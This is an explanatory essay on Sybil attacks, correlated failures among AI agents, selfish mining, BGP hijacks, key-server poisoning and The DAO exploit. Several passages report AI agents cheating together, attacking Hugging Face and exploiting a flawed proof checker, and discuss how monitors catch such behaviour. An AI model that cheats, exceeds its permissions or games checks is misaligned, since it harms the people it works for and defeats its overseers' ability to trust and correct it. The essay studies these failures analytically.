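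The other remedy he tested is vouching, in which members admit people they know. It requires almost no resources, but it favours newcomers who already have friends among the members. If a newcomer needs five vouchers, five bad members can also admit as many fakes as they like, and those fakes can vouch for others. The AgentValve design allows for fakes and limits how much money honest agents can lose to them.

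Since 2022, Ethereum has instead required participants who want to help decide the order of payments to lock up a deposit of at least 32 ether, its currency. They lose some or all of it if the network catches them signing contradictory statements. Votes are proportional to the money deposited, so splitting it among many identities gives no extra influence. This system uses far less electricity than mining, but it favours the rich, who can use the returns on their deposits to buy more influence.

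Proof of work and proof of stake are good defenses against the Sybil attack. With either one, the system depends on honest owners holding most of the computing power or the money, however few those owners are, rather than on most of its agents being honest.

Proof of personhood is meant to give each person one identity. World, an identity project, does this by scanning people's irises. In principle this is the most equal of the remedies, but people must give up some privacy and travel to a scanner, which favours those who live near one. People can also sell or lend their credentials, which favours anyone willing to buy them. Somebody also has to build the scanners and decide when two scans are of the same person.

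That makes it a form of trusted certification. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, following Douceur, describes this as the only approach that could eliminate the attack completely. The survey adds that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each participant gets only one certificate. In practice, people have to check this by hand or in person, and somebody has to cancel lost and stolen certificates.

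For AI agents, proof of personhood identifies the owner rather than the agent. This may be what a voting system needs, because the system could then give each owner one vote, no matter how many agents they run. But proof of personhood does not show whether the owner is honest.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows what can happen when nobody limits the number of identities. Its agents post, comment, vote and earn a reputation score called karma. In early 2026 it claimed 1.5 million registered agents, and many people took it for a self-organising society of machines.

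*Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, found that about 17,000 people owned Moltbook's 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register millions more with a simple loop, because the site did not limit the rate of registration. It also had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI, so a person could post as one by sending an ordinary web request. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* concluded that the site was heavily centralised despite its headline numbers.

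Moltbook didn't use Byzantine agreement, but if it had, the rule would have tolerated 499,999 traitors among its 1.5 million agents. Even if all of those agents had been honest, one person could have broken the limit by registering another 750,000. If the site had given each owner one vote instead, the same person would have needed about 8,500 fake owners. That would have been harder but still feasible, since Wiz's figures don't show that each owner account belonged to a different person.

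The site also failed to verify who wrote each post. A misconfigured database let anyone on the internet read the secret tokens that agents used to log in, so an attacker could post as any agent on the platform. Signatures can't prove who wrote a post if anyone can read the signing keys. The same fault let outsiders change the database directly, including other agents' posts, without impersonating anyone. Wiz says this casts doubt on the posts, votes and karma from that period.

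Moltbook is better evidence of how little a count of agents means by default than of whether the remedies for Sybil attacks work, because it hadn't adopted any of them. Its founder said an AI had written all the code, and Wiz attributes the missing checks to how new such sites are. Moltbook also had a central operator, so its team was able to repair the database within a few hours of Wiz's first message.

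### When agents fail together

Even if the system has verified that its hundred agents are separate and all have honest owners, the agents can still be wrong. Honest mistakes count toward the one-third limit just as lies do, so the panel can tolerate at most 33 agents that are either mistaken or lying.

If each of a hundred agents fails with probability 0.1, ten fail on average. If the failures are independent, the chance of 34 or more is about one in 14 billion. If one shared cause makes all hundred fail together with probability 0.1, the chance is one in ten. Testing the agents one at a time wouldn't reveal the difference, since each fails a tenth of the time in both cases. Adding agents with the same shared cause wouldn't reduce the risk, since even a thousand would still fail together one time in ten.

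Most real populations are somewhere in between, but even a rare shared cause makes the calculation for independent failures irrelevant. If something makes all the agents fail together once in a thousand decisions, the risk is at least one in a thousand, about 14 million times the risk from independent failures.

Copies of one model have the same weights, the numbers set in training, so an input that misleads one copy is likely to mislead many others. Suppose a panel of a hundred copies checks a translation of a Portuguese property contract. If the model has learned the wrong meaning for a legal term, the panel may approve a mistranslation almost unanimously, and the translator may be another copy that made the mistake for the same reason. Copies don't always agree, because they can have different instructions, tools and memories, and the software usually picks their words partly at random,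 but these differences don't remove a gap in what the model has learned.

Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that agents' bad behaviour can be correlated, as their mistakes can. Anderson says many agents could suddenly start misbehaving together because they pick up a bad idea from one another, or because they all meet the same trigger in a shared environment, such as a popular website or a company's main code repository. This doesn't require a secret long-term plan, because agents can behave well until something in the situation changes what they are trying to do. Evidence that a model has no stable hidden goals therefore doesn't rule out this kind of sudden, shared misbehaviour.

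The main evidence is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026, in which some agents justified carrying on by noting that their peers were doing it. Anderson cautions that the agents probably found their shared message board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have spread techniques and excuses more than the intention to cheat. Anderson also cites Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found that this kind of spread between agents is currently easy to mitigate. Triggers in a shared environment seem harder to deal with, since agents that never communicate can still read the same page.

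One response is to use models from several families, meaning models that different developers trained separately. Suppose each family fails as a unit with probability 0.1, independently of the others.

| Model families | Agents in each | Chance that 34 or more of 100 agents fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10% |
| 2 | 50 | 19% |
| 4 | 25 | 5.2% |
| 10 | 10 | 1.3% |
| 20 | 5 | 0.24% |

Two families are worse than one, because the panel loses half its members if either family fails. The damage is smaller, though, since the other half still works. A panel split equally among families needs at least four of them to survive the loss of one, as in the problem of the four generals, with families as the generals. Even with twenty families, the risk is about one in 400, far higher than one in 14 billion.

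These figures are also optimistic. Developers train on much of the same internet text, often with similar methods, so their models probably make some of the same mistakes. Anderson expects the correlation between families to depend on what causes the failure, but does not measure it. There may not be twenty families good enough for the job. In an open system, an agent's owner can also claim to be using any model, so somebody has to check these claims to keep the mixture balanced.

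Mixing families helps much more when one agent monitors another than when agents vote. In the simple model above, using two families makes a vote less safe, but with monitoring, a bad action gets through only when both families fail. That happens one time in a hundred, a tenth as often as with a single family. Anderson recommends that monitors always be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from a different family, and says that using a different family is still unusual.

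### Selfish mining

Honest participants can also stop being honest when dishonesty is more profitable. Bitcoin's rules require miners to publish each block as soon as they find it. *Majority is not Enough* (Eyal and Sirer, 2013) showed that miners with less than half of the computing power can sometimes earn more by delaying publication, which most people had for years assumed was not the case.

Miners usually work in pools, which share the rewards so that members get a steadier income. A pool can gain by keeping its blocks secret for a while:

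1. The pool finds a block and starts work on the next one without telling anyone. Everybody else is still trying to extend the older public record.
2. If the pool finds another block first, it has a lead of two. It lets the others work until they are only one block behind and then publishes everything. The pool's version is longer, so all the nodes switch to it and the others have worked for nothing.
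3. If the others find a block while the pool has only one secret block, the pool publishes that block at once. There are now two versions of the same length, and the next block decides between them.

The pool loses some of these races, so it wastes work too. But above a certain size, it wastes proportionally less than everyone else. Bitcoin then makes mining easier to keep blocks coming at the usual rate, so the pool ends up with a larger share of the rewards. Eyal and Sirer write γ for the fraction of honest miners who build on the pool's block when there is a tie. Selfish mining then pays for a pool whose share of the computing power is more than

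$$\frac{1-\gamma}{3-2\gamma}$$

The threshold is a third if no honest miners build on the pool's block (γ = 0), a quarter if half of them do (γ = 1/2), and zero if all of them do (γ = 1). Under the revenue formula, when γ = 0, a pool with 40 percent of the power gets about 48 percent of the blocks, but a pool with 30 percent gets only 27 percent and would do better to follow the rules. When γ = 1/2, the smaller pool gets about 33 percent, so selfish mining pays.

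Fake identities don't help a pool find more blocks, but they can help it get more of its blocks accepted. Honest miners work on whichever block they hear about first, so a pool can fill the network with nodes that do no mining but pass on its block quickly and ignore the rival block. This brings γ close to one and the threshold close to zero.

Eyal and Sirer proposed that miners who see a tie should choose between the two blocks at random. This would fix γ at a half and the threshold at a quarter. They pointed out that some pools were already larger than that. They also expected a successful selfish pool to grow until it had a majority and controlled the currency, since its members earn more as it gets bigger.

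Bitcoin hasn't suffered that collapse. *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin* (2015) reported that nobody had yet observed selfish mining on its network, and partly explained this by noting that the strategy pays only for large, well-connected pools. But the paper also showed that Eyal and Sirer's strategy isn't the best one available, so a pool too small to meet their thresholds may still profit from breaking the rules in another way.

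### Qubic's campaign against Monero

The first big public test came in 2025 on a smaller network, Monero. This cryptocurrency hides who is paying whom and, like Bitcoin, relies on proof of work. Qubic is another blockchain network, whose miners rent out their computing power for other tasks. In July, according to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, Qubic announced that it would capture 51 percent of Monero's mining power during August. It sold the Monero coins it mined to buy back its own token and pay its miners bonuses. The Block's *Qubic's bid for 51% of Monero's hashrate sparks controversy* reports that Qubic's founder, Sergey Ivancheglo, also said the network would stop reporting its mining power after 2 August, which made his later claims harder to check.

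In August, Qubic claimed a 51 percent takeover of Monero. Lee and Kim (2025) tested this claim in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*. Monero's blocks don't show who mined them, so they combined records from Monero nodes with data that Monero's users had collected from Qubic's network, and checked the results against keys Qubic later released. They attributed 13,782 of 58,944 blocks to Qubic, or 23.38 percent. Qubic's share approached or briefly passed 50 percent in a few individual hours, but never reached 51 percent over a whole day or week.

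The hourly peaks are weak evidence of a majority. Monero produces about 30 blocks an hour, so a miner with 35 percent of the mining power would, by luck, find at least half of them in about one hour in fifteen.

Qubic did withhold blocks, though not very well. In the ten periods when Lee and Kim found signs of sustained selfish mining, it averaged 28.33 percent of the power. Hardly any honest miners built on its blocks in a tie, probably because those blocks reached them late, so γ was close to zero and the threshold was about a third. Eyal and Sirer's formula therefore predicts that Qubic would earn less than it would have by mining honestly. Over those periods and the gaps after them, it earned 11,045 blocks, when honest mining with the same power should have earned about 11,505. At least eleven times, it even produced two blocks that competed with each other.

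The attacker ended up 4 percent worse off than an honest miner, as Monero's incentives intend, but the loss was small. A Monero block pays about 0.6 coins, so at the prices of those months the missing 460 blocks were worth between 65,000 and 95,000 dollars. That isn't much for a campaign that made Qubic famous. Publicity, which Monero's rules couldn't take away, may have been a large part of the gain.

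In what economists call a Goldfinger attack, the attacker profits by damaging a currency rather than by earning it. Lee and Kim consider whether this explains Qubic's attack on Monero. They find no lasting effect on Monero's price, which ended the period down 1 percent while Qubic's own token fell 43 percent, but price data can't establish Qubic's motive.

Qubic also did damage without a majority. While it was active, other miners lost more blocks, and the network more often discarded several blocks in a row. Some Monero users connected to Qubic's network, reconstructed its secret blocks from the messages between its computers, and tried to publish them early. Qubic encrypted the messages, and users reported that they had recovered the key. Qubic then changed the encryption several times and began to leave payments out of the data it shared with its own miners, so that outsiders could no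 longer rebuild a block in time. Lee and Kim can't establish that the users' efforts changed the outcome, partly because Monero's protocol had no mechanism for coordinating them.

On 14 September 2025, the Monero network discarded 18 blocks in a row, the most in its history. BeInCrypto's *Monero Stability Questioned as Chain Suffers 18 Block Reorg* (2025) reports that this erased 118 payments. Users normally treat a payment as final after ten blocks, but Crypto News Australia's *Monero Jumps 7% Despite 18-Block Reorg and Security Concerns* notes that this wait didn't protect everyone affected. Suspicion fell on Qubic, but the Japanese exchange bitbank's *Monero上で18ブロックの再編成が発生 約117件の取引が無効化* describes the cause as unknown and says that Ivancheglo denied involvement.

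Monero's researchers advised people to wait for more than ten blocks. They also suggested a temporary system of checkpoints, in which nodes would download verified block data from trusted community servers. This would prevent another long reversal, but somebody would have to run the servers and decide which blocks to approve. Rucknium, one of the researchers, told the community to expect checkpoints anyway, and ForkLog reports that he thinks Monero would have to give up some decentralisation to counter Qubic.

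## What happens when every rule is obeyed and its purpose is defeated?

Qubic withheld blocks that honest miners publish at once, so Monero's users could identify the rule it had broken. In some other failures of distributed systems, the machines followed their rules and the outcome was still the opposite of what the rules' designers wanted. This happened to Internet routing in 2008, an investment fund on Ethereum in 2016, and a network of encryption key servers in 2019.

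### The YouTube block that escaped from Pakistan

The internet joins tens of thousands of networks that belong to phone companies, universities, cloud providers and others. No central map shows which network serves which addresses. Instead, each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours the blocks of addresses it can deliver traffic to, and the neighbours pass the announcement on to theirs.

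Under BGP, a router accepts its neighbours' announcements unless its operator has set up a filter. If two announcements cover the same address, the router follows the one for the smaller block of addresses, just as a postal worker with one instruction for Lisbon and another for a single street there would follow the one for the street. Both rules are sensible. The first let the internet grow without anyone having to approve each new route. The second lets a company lend a few of its addresses to an office on another network without rearranging the rest.

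Together, however, these rules let one network attract traffic meant for everyone else. This happened on 25 April 1997 to a small American provider with the network number 7007. Its director described the incident to other operators the next day in *7007 Explanation and Apology* (Bono, 1997). At 11:30 in the morning, a customer had sent the company's router 23,000 routes, and the company had no filter to refuse them. For reasons Bono couldn't explain, the router split the routes into smaller blocks and erased the record of where they had come from. It then announced the resulting routes, more than 73,000 of them, as its own. Other networks preferred these routes because they covered smaller blocks than the real ones.

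The company cut its link to Sprint, the carrier that was spreading the routes, after 15 minutes. At 12:15 it unplugged everything. Ten minutes later Sprint called to say it could still see the routes, which confused the staff because the router had no power. Sprint's technicians couldn't clear them, and some remained on another network until about seven in the evening. That day, Van Allen (1997) wrote in *Wow, AS7007!* that nearly anyone with a BGP router could crash the world's routing tables.

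A faulty router started the trouble in 1997, but in 2008 no router had to malfunction. Pakistan's government had ordered the country's internet providers to block YouTube. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2008), in *A Pakistani ISP "Hijacks" Youtube*, pointed out that the obvious way to do this is to filter out traffic to the site's addresses. Pakistan Telecom instead announced its own route to those addresses, so that its users' traffic would never reach YouTube. YouTube was announcing a block of 1,024 addresses, and Pakistan Telecom announced the 256 of them that included the website. The announcement leaked to PCCW Global, the carrier that connected Pakistan Telecom to other countries, and PCCW passed it on.

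RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking*, by the organisation that manages internet addresses in Europe, reconstructs what followed on 24 February:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:47 | Pakistan Telecom announces the block of 256 addresses |
| 18:49 | The false route reaches its widest spread |
| 20:07 | YouTube announces the same block of 256, so routers choose between the two on other grounds, such as the shorter path |
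| 20:18 | YouTube announces two blocks of 128, which beat both |
| 20:51 | The false route starts to show a longer path, so more routers choose YouTube's |
| 21:01 | PCCW withdraws all of Pakistan Telecom's own routes |

NANOG's *YouTube Hijacked* (2008), a presentation to North American network operators, reports that 97 networks carried the false route within about two and a half minutes. YouTube took 80 minutes to respond. Its best countermove, announcing blocks of 128 addresses, used the same rule that had caused the problem. But many networks ignore blocks that small, and only 21 of the networks that RIPE NCC monitors ever passed them on, compared with 105 for the block of 256.

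YouTube could reduce the damage by announcing competing routes, but the false route disappeared only when staff at PCCW decided to stop carrying it, after two hours and 14 minutes. PCCW happened to connect Pakistan Telecom to the rest of the internet, but it wasn't a central controller. It could have filtered the announcement from the start, and RIPE NCC recommends that operators do so, but BGP doesn't require it.

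### Registries that certify routes

The repair is a system of certificates called RPKI, for Resource Public Key Infrastructure. It relies on the five regional registries that already handed out internet addresses, each responsible for a part of the world. Roughly, it works like this:

1. A registry certifies that an organisation holds a certain block of addresses. If the organisation passes part of the block to someone else, it can certify them in turn.
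2. The holder signs a record that names the network allowed to announce the block, and the smallest pieces into which that network may divide it.
3. Other networks download all these records and compare them with the announcements they receive. An announcement is valid if a record matches it. It is invalid if some record covers those addresses but none matches, and unknown if no record covers them.
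4. Each network decides what to do about invalid announcements. The safest policy against hijackers is to drop them.

If YouTube had signed a record in 2008 for its block of 1,024 addresses and allowed no smaller blocks, Pakistan Telecom's announcement of 256 of those addresses would have been invalid because it came from the wrong network and the block was too small. But YouTube's own emergency announcement of the same 256 addresses would also have been invalid because of its size. To keep that defence available, YouTube would have had to authorise the smaller blocks beforehand.

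On 1 May 2024, RPKI records covered a majority of routes for the first time under IPv4, the older of the internet's two address systems, according to *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory and Snijders, 2024). *Routing security in APAC* (2026), by the Asia-Pacific registry APNIC, reports that 60.3 percent of IPv4 routes were valid in February 2026, 37.7 percent had no record and 2 percent were invalid. In June, an automated report on a RIPE mailing list (2026) counted 705,032 valid routes out of 1,058,575, or 66.6 percent. China probably accounts for a good part of the rise, since coverage there went from 4 to 81 percent between April and July, according to *China Rolls out the ROAs* by Kentik, a company that monitors internet traffic.

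Signing records does nothing unless other networks act on them, and most don't. APNIC found in February that only 26.6 percent of its measuring points were protected by a network that drops invalid routes. It attributes this partly to operators' fear of dropping legitimate traffic. However, many large carriers do drop invalid routes, and most long-distance traffic goes through those carriers. As a result, Kentik finds, invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet.

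In June 2026 the Indian carrier Rcom repeated Pakistan Telecom's mistake. India had ordered a temporary block on the messaging app Telegram because of cheating in a medical entrance exam, and Rcom announced Telegram's addresses as its own. The false routes leaked abroad through Rcom's only international carrier, which didn't filter them. But Madory (2026) reports in *When Local Blocks Go Global* that the hijacked route he examined reached only 1.6 percent of Kentik's observation points. He thinks this was likely because Telegram had signed records for all its routes.

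This is good evidence for RPKI, though not a clean comparison with 2008. The route in Madory's example was for the same block Telegram normally announces, not a smaller one, so some networks would have chosen Telegram's route anyway. Telegram then announced smaller blocks to win the traffic back, and about nine hours after the first hijack, Rcom began hijacking those too.

RPKI also checks only which network is at the end of a route, so a hijacker can get round it by claiming to be a neighbour of the rightful network. A newer kind of record, which lists a network's actual providers, would expose many such claims, but APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) found that only about 0.5 percent of networks had published one.

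### What if the registry is wrong?

The protection also creates a risk, which Cooper, Heilman and colleagues described in *On the Risk of Misbehaving RPKI Authorities* (2013), when RPKI was still very small. RPKI's designers had assumed that registries were trustworthy and routes were under attack. Cooper and colleagues instead asked what would happen if a registry made a mistake, was hacked or had to obey a court.

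They compare the registry to a landlord who can evict a tenant without going to court. It can revoke a certificate on its own, and the holder can get a new one only from someone higher up the same hierarchy. An authority can also target a single record. In their example, the American carrier Sprint wants to invalidate one record signed by its customer Continental Broadband. Revoking Continental's certificate would invalidate four other records too, and people would notice. But Sprint can replace the certificate with one that leaves out a few addresses, so that only the target becomes invalid.

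The affected network may be in another country and have no say in how the registry is run. Cooper and colleagues found that the North American registry could reach records for networks in Europe and the Middle East, because it had certified Sprint and Sprint's addresses had ended up there. A network that receives the records can protect itself from a faulty registry by using invalid routes as a last resort instead of dropping them. But then a hijacker who announces a smaller block gets through, because the network has no valid route for exactly that block to prefer. Cooper and colleagues conclude that dropping invalid routes works best against hijackers but worst against a faulty registry.

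Orange España, Spain's second-largest mobile operator, experienced this on 3 January 2024. APNIC's *Digging into the Orange España Hack* (2024) describes how someone logged into its account at the European registry with a leaked password, "ripeadmin", and signed false records naming another network as the rightful one for Orange's addresses. Two of these records made more than a thousand of Orange's routes invalid. Carriers that enforced RPKI stopped carrying those routes, and the number of Orange's routes in circulation fell from about 9,200 to 7,400. Customers lost service for nearly four hours, until the company's engineers regained the account.

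APNIC argues that RPKI was no more to blame than a router would be if someone stole its password. That seems fair, but the password stolen in this attack was much less useful to an attacker before other networks' routers began to act on the records. The carriers also followed exactly the rule to drop announcements that didn't match the signed records, even though its purpose was to keep Orange's traffic flowing to Orange. Kentik describes a smaller case in which one misconfigured record took down North Korea's internet, which has only four blocks of addresses.

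A stolen login and a mistake caused those two outages, and neither shows a registry abusing its power. *From the Consent of the Routed*, by Heilman, Cooper and colleagues, proposes tools that would make abuse easier to spot by tracking changes to the records. This would help victims to complain but wouldn't stop a registry from acting. *Implications of Security Enhancements and Interventions for Core Internet Infrastructure* (Goldberg and Forrest, 2014) describes a general pattern in which engineers add hierarchies to a decentralised design because they are a convenient way to keep it consistent, and whoever is at the top can then use the hierarchy to enforce other policies too.

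### Key servers that couldn't forget

OpenPGP is a standard for encrypting messages and signing files. To write to Ana privately, Ben needs her public key and has to know it is really hers. OpenPGP lets people vouch for one another's keys. Someone who has checked Ana's key in person signs it, and anyone who trusts that person can then rely on the key.

For many years, people published their keys on SKS, a network of volunteer-run servers. Anyone could add a signature to anyone's key, and nobody could delete one. Whenever two servers compared their lists, each copied whatever it lacked. The purpose was to resist coercion. If a government forced one operator to remove a dissident's key, or a signature that vouched for it, the other servers would put it back. Each server only had to follow a simple local rule, and no one had to decide whose deletion requests were legitimate.

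In the last week of June 2019, somebody used this to attach huge numbers of junk signatures to the keys of Robert J. Hansen and Daniel Kahn Gillmor, two well-known OpenPGP developers. The servers accepted the signatures and copied them to one another, as they would real ones. Hansen said publicly that the attack used a defect in the OpenPGP protocol itself. The standard set no limit on the number of signatures, and the servers could handle about 150,000 on a single key, but GnuPG, the most widely used OpenPGP program, could not. Importing a flooded key was likely to break GnuPG in ways that were hard for users to diagnose.

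Developers had long feared this kind of attack, as the title of Sophos' *OpenPGP experts targeted by long feared poisoning attack* (2019) indicates. According to the technology publisher Packt, someone had flooded the key of GnuPG's lead developer a year earlier. In *SKS Keyserver Network Under Attack*, Hansen (2019) knew of only three affected keys by 30 June. The larger danger was that the attacker would pick other targets. Packt notes that OpenPGP is mainly used to check software packages for Linux, so a flood of signatures on a key used for those checks could have stopped people from installing security updates. Hansen was especially worried about users who install GnuPG once and never touch it again, since they would eventually import a bad key and not know why the program had stopped working.

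The design that stopped governments from forcing an operator to remove a key also stopped operators from removing the attacker's junk. Nobody ever cleaned up the network, but within about two weeks GnuPG's developers released a workaround, a version that by default ignored all signatures from other people on keys it fetched from a server. This stopped the flood from doing harm, but it also discarded the honest signatures people had used to vouch for each other's keys.

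Others moved to a new server, keys.openpgp.org, which launched that same month. It emails an address before listing a key under it, omits third-party signatures, and lets owners remove their addresses. Ross (2019), in *SKS Keyserver Network Under Attack*, reports that Nixpkgs, a large collection of software packages, had made it the default by 2 July and that two popular encryption programs would follow. Ross regretted that it had no decentralised version. If several operators each filter and delete entries as they see fit, their lists diverge, and copying missing entries back from other lists also restores those an operator deleted on purpose.

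The old network was also less decentralised than it looked. Most programs found its servers through a single web address run by one volunteer, whose key was the third to fill up with junk. He closed that service in 2021 after people demanded under European privacy law that their data be deleted. The servers had no way to delete it. Some servers still exchange keys.

### The DAO

In the spring of 2016, more than 10,000 people invested about 12 million ether, then worth around 150 million dollars, in a fund called The DAO. It had no managers. The fund was a smart contract, written mostly by the German company Slock.it, and its investors were to vote on which projects to finance. Under its published terms, the code was the agreement, and no explanation of the code could add to it or change it.

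Investors who disagreed with the majority could leave. The contract would set up a new fund for them and move their share of the ether into it. This rule existed for a good reason, because without it a majority could vote to pay all the money to itself. When an investor left, the code did four things in order:

1. It looked up how much the investor owned.
2. It moved that amount to the investor's new fund.
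3. It sent any reward the investor was still owed, which meant running the investor's own program if the reward went to one.
4. It set the investor's balance to zero.

On 17 June, an investor's program used the third step to ask to leave again. The contract hadn't yet set the balance to zero, so it moved the same amount again and again. The computer scientist Phil Daian explained in *Analysis of the DAO exploit* (2016) how the attacker could start over after each round, by transferring the ownership tokens to another account just before the contract wiped the balance. Within hours, about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the fund, had gone into a new fund that the attacker controlled. Every computer on Ethereum ran the code and agreed on the result.

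A different rule gave people time to react by requiring money in a new fund to stay there for at least 27 days. Meanwhile, a group of volunteers used the same flaw to take most of the remaining ether before another attacker could. They intended to return it, but nothing in the contract distinguished their withdrawals from the attacker's.

Ethereum's developers first proposed that miners refuse any transaction that moved the attacker's ether. This rule had its own loophole, because a miner often can't tell what a transaction does without running it and would collect no fee after refusing it. Anyone could have kept the miners busy without paying. The developers dropped the plan at the end of June.

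They then turned to a hard fork, which is a change to a blockchain's rules that splits off everyone who doesn't adopt it. The new software moved the fund's ether, including the attacker's, into a contract that only paid investors back. In an online poll weighted by holdings, about 87 percent of the vote was in favour, but the voters held only around one-twentieth of all ether. On 20 July, 33 days after the attack, most miners and exchanges switched to the new software.

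A minority continued to follow the old rules. Their chain, now called Ethereum Classic, still exists, and the attacker kept the coins on it. Anyone who owned ether before the split had the same amount on both chains afterward.

### Was it theft?

The day after the attack, an open letter purportedly from the attacker described the withdrawals as a legitimate use of a feature. Nobody could confirm who had written it, but the argument is serious. The terms stated that the code was the whole agreement, investors could have read the code, and it ran as written. On this view, the investors had made a bad bargain and wanted to change it afterwards.

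The argument against this is that nobody joined the fund agreeing that one investor could take a third of it. Slock.it had presented the exit as a way for investors to recover their own share. The attacker evidently knew that, since the attacker's calling program had no use except to collect the same share repeatedly. If a bug makes a cash machine pay out too much, a customer who keeps coming back all night until it is empty can't plausibly claim that the bank agreed.

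The clause about the code makes this harder, because most banks don't tell their customers that whatever the machine does is right. But people wrote that clause for a purpose too, and investors could reasonably read it as a promise that no manager would interfere with their money. Using the clause against them applies its wording without regard to its purpose, which is also how the fund was emptied.

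Many supporters of Ethereum Classic did not want to defend the attacker. Their better argument was that if people can rewrite a ledger for a good reason, they can also do it for a bad one, and that governments and powerful investors would now ask them to. Supporters of the fork could answer that this power had always existed, since a blockchain's rules are whatever most of its users run, and that using it once had taken weeks of public argument. The two sides disagreed less about the attacker than about whether a mistaken outcome is worse than a precedent for correcting one.

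The fork created no permanent body that could reverse payments. But for a few weeks, a small group of developers decided which remedies users could choose from, and a few mining pools and exchanges largely decided which chain would have any value. Other blockchains have since intervened in emergencies.

### Would a better specification have helped?

In 1958, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle or roller skates, so someone has to decide. Lon Fuller replied with the example of a working army truck that some residents want to put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Few people would doubt that the truck is a vehicle, but keeping it out may not serve the rule's purpose.

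Code largely removes Hart's problem, because a program always produces an answer, but it makes Fuller's worse. A park keeper can look at the memorial and let it in, while a router that selects the smaller address block cannot consider the reason for doing so. At PCCW, in the GnuPG project and among Ethereum's users, the people who stepped in had to work out the purpose of the rule, which the rule itself did not state.

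Engineers tend to reply that these were simply bad rules. They argue that if the designers had written down what they wanted and proved that the program did it, nobody would have needed to step in. Such a proof, called formal verification, is a much stronger guarantee than testing because it covers every possible input, not just the ones somebody thought to try.

For The DAO, the reply is largely right. Setting the balance to zero before sending anything would have closed the hole, and smart-contract developers now do this routinely. An attempt to prove that no investor could take out more than their own share would have failed and revealed the flaw. But a designer would have had to think of proving that, and might instead have proved that the fund never pays out more than it holds. That property sounds just as sensible, and it held throughout the attack. Programmers had publicly described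 this kind of flaw in the days before the attack, and on 12 June Slock.it assured investors that their money was safe.

The key servers are a more mixed case. Limiting each key to, say, a thousand signatures wouldn't solve the problem, because on a server that can't delete anything, an attacker could add a thousand worthless ones first and leave no room for genuine ones. Gillmor has proposed a better rule, under which servers publish a signature only if the key's owner has approved it. That would stop the flooding without any central judge, which supports the reply. It wouldn't deal with the privacy requests, though, because the servers' purpose was to resist demands for deletion and somebody now had a legal right to make one. No specification can satisfy both that purpose and that right, so someone has to choose between them.

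Routing is the hardest case for the reply. A perfectly verified BGP router would still have sent YouTube's traffic to Pakistan, because it lacked information about who had a right to the addresses. That information depends on allocations, contracts and company takeovers, so a mathematical proof can't supply it. RPKI improves the specification and has prevented a good deal of damage, but it relies on registries to assert who has that right. Orange España's routers and cables were working on the day someone else made the assertion. APNIC's *RPKI vs social engineering* (2026) describes a July 2025 hijack that combined a technical attack with deception, and the registries had to coordinate their response.

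Verification is most useful when a rule's whole purpose concerns things inside the system, such as balances in a contract. Even then, the proof is reliable only if the checking program has no flaws, and AI agents have already exploited a flawed one. Designers can make software safer by adding a property to check after each failure. But five days before the attack, Slock.it's engineers had looked at the kind of flaw it used and decided it didn't matter.

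## Do rule-abiding agents add up to a rule-abiding system?

The failures of BGP, the key servers and The DAO each began when one participant did something the designers hadn't intended. A system can also fail when every participant behaves as intended. This can happen when the property the designers want doesn't compose. A property composes if a group has it whenever every member has it.

Bitcoin relies on a property that composes. If no single payment gives out more than it takes in, then neither do all the payments together, so the nodes can safely check payments one at a time. Many other properties don't compose. Any depositor may empty her account on any day, but a bank can't pay all its depositors on the same day. Architecture usually checks one action or one agent at a time, and such checks can guarantee a property of the whole group only if that property composes.

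### Pigou's two roads

In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou described a case in which sensible individual choices produce a poor result for everyone. In the modern version, drivers can take either of two roads between two towns. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road is shorter but gets crowded, and takes *x* hours when a fraction *x* of the drivers use it.

The narrow road never takes longer than the wide one, so everyone uses it and everyone needs an hour. If half the drivers took the wide road, they would still need an hour, but the other half would need only 30 minutes. The average journey, in hours, is

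$$x \cdot x + (1-x) \cdot 1$$

which is smallest when *x* is one half, at 0.75 hours. Free choice doesn't lead there, because a driver who moves to the wide road speeds up other people's journeys and gains nothing.

Economists and computer scientists call the ratio between the two averages the price of anarchy. Here it is 1 divided by 0.75, or 4/3. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?* (2002) that it never exceeds 4/3 in a road network of any size, as long as the delay on each road rises linearly with traffic. This supports the case for doing without a controller. Even a perfect traffic authority that directed every car in such a network could cut the average journey time by at most a quarter, and it would have to know where everyone was going.

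The bound depends heavily on delay growing linearly with traffic. Suppose the narrow road instead takes *x*¹⁰ hours, so that it flows freely until most drivers are on it and then jams. Free choice still gives everyone an hour, but the best split now averages about 17 minutes, so the price of anarchy is 3.5. It grows without limit as the curve gets steeper. Computer networks can behave more like this road than the linear one, as the link at Berkeley did in 1986.

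A toll would fix Pigou's original case without anyone directing the cars. If the toll is worth half an hour of drivers' time, they use the narrow road only until it takes 30 minutes, which is the best split. But somebody has to set the toll, and the right amount depends on how total traffic on the road affects travel time.

### The flash crash

Nobody has proved a comparable bound for financial markets. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators of futures and shares. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length.

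At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company's selling program targeted 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

That is less cautious than it sounds. The program sells more only when the market is busier, but volume is a poor measure of how many people want to buy. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program aims to sell 900 in the next. If the buyers don't want to keep those contracts and quickly trade them among themselves, the volume may rise to 20,000. The program then aims to sell 1,800, although nobody new has arrived to hold them.

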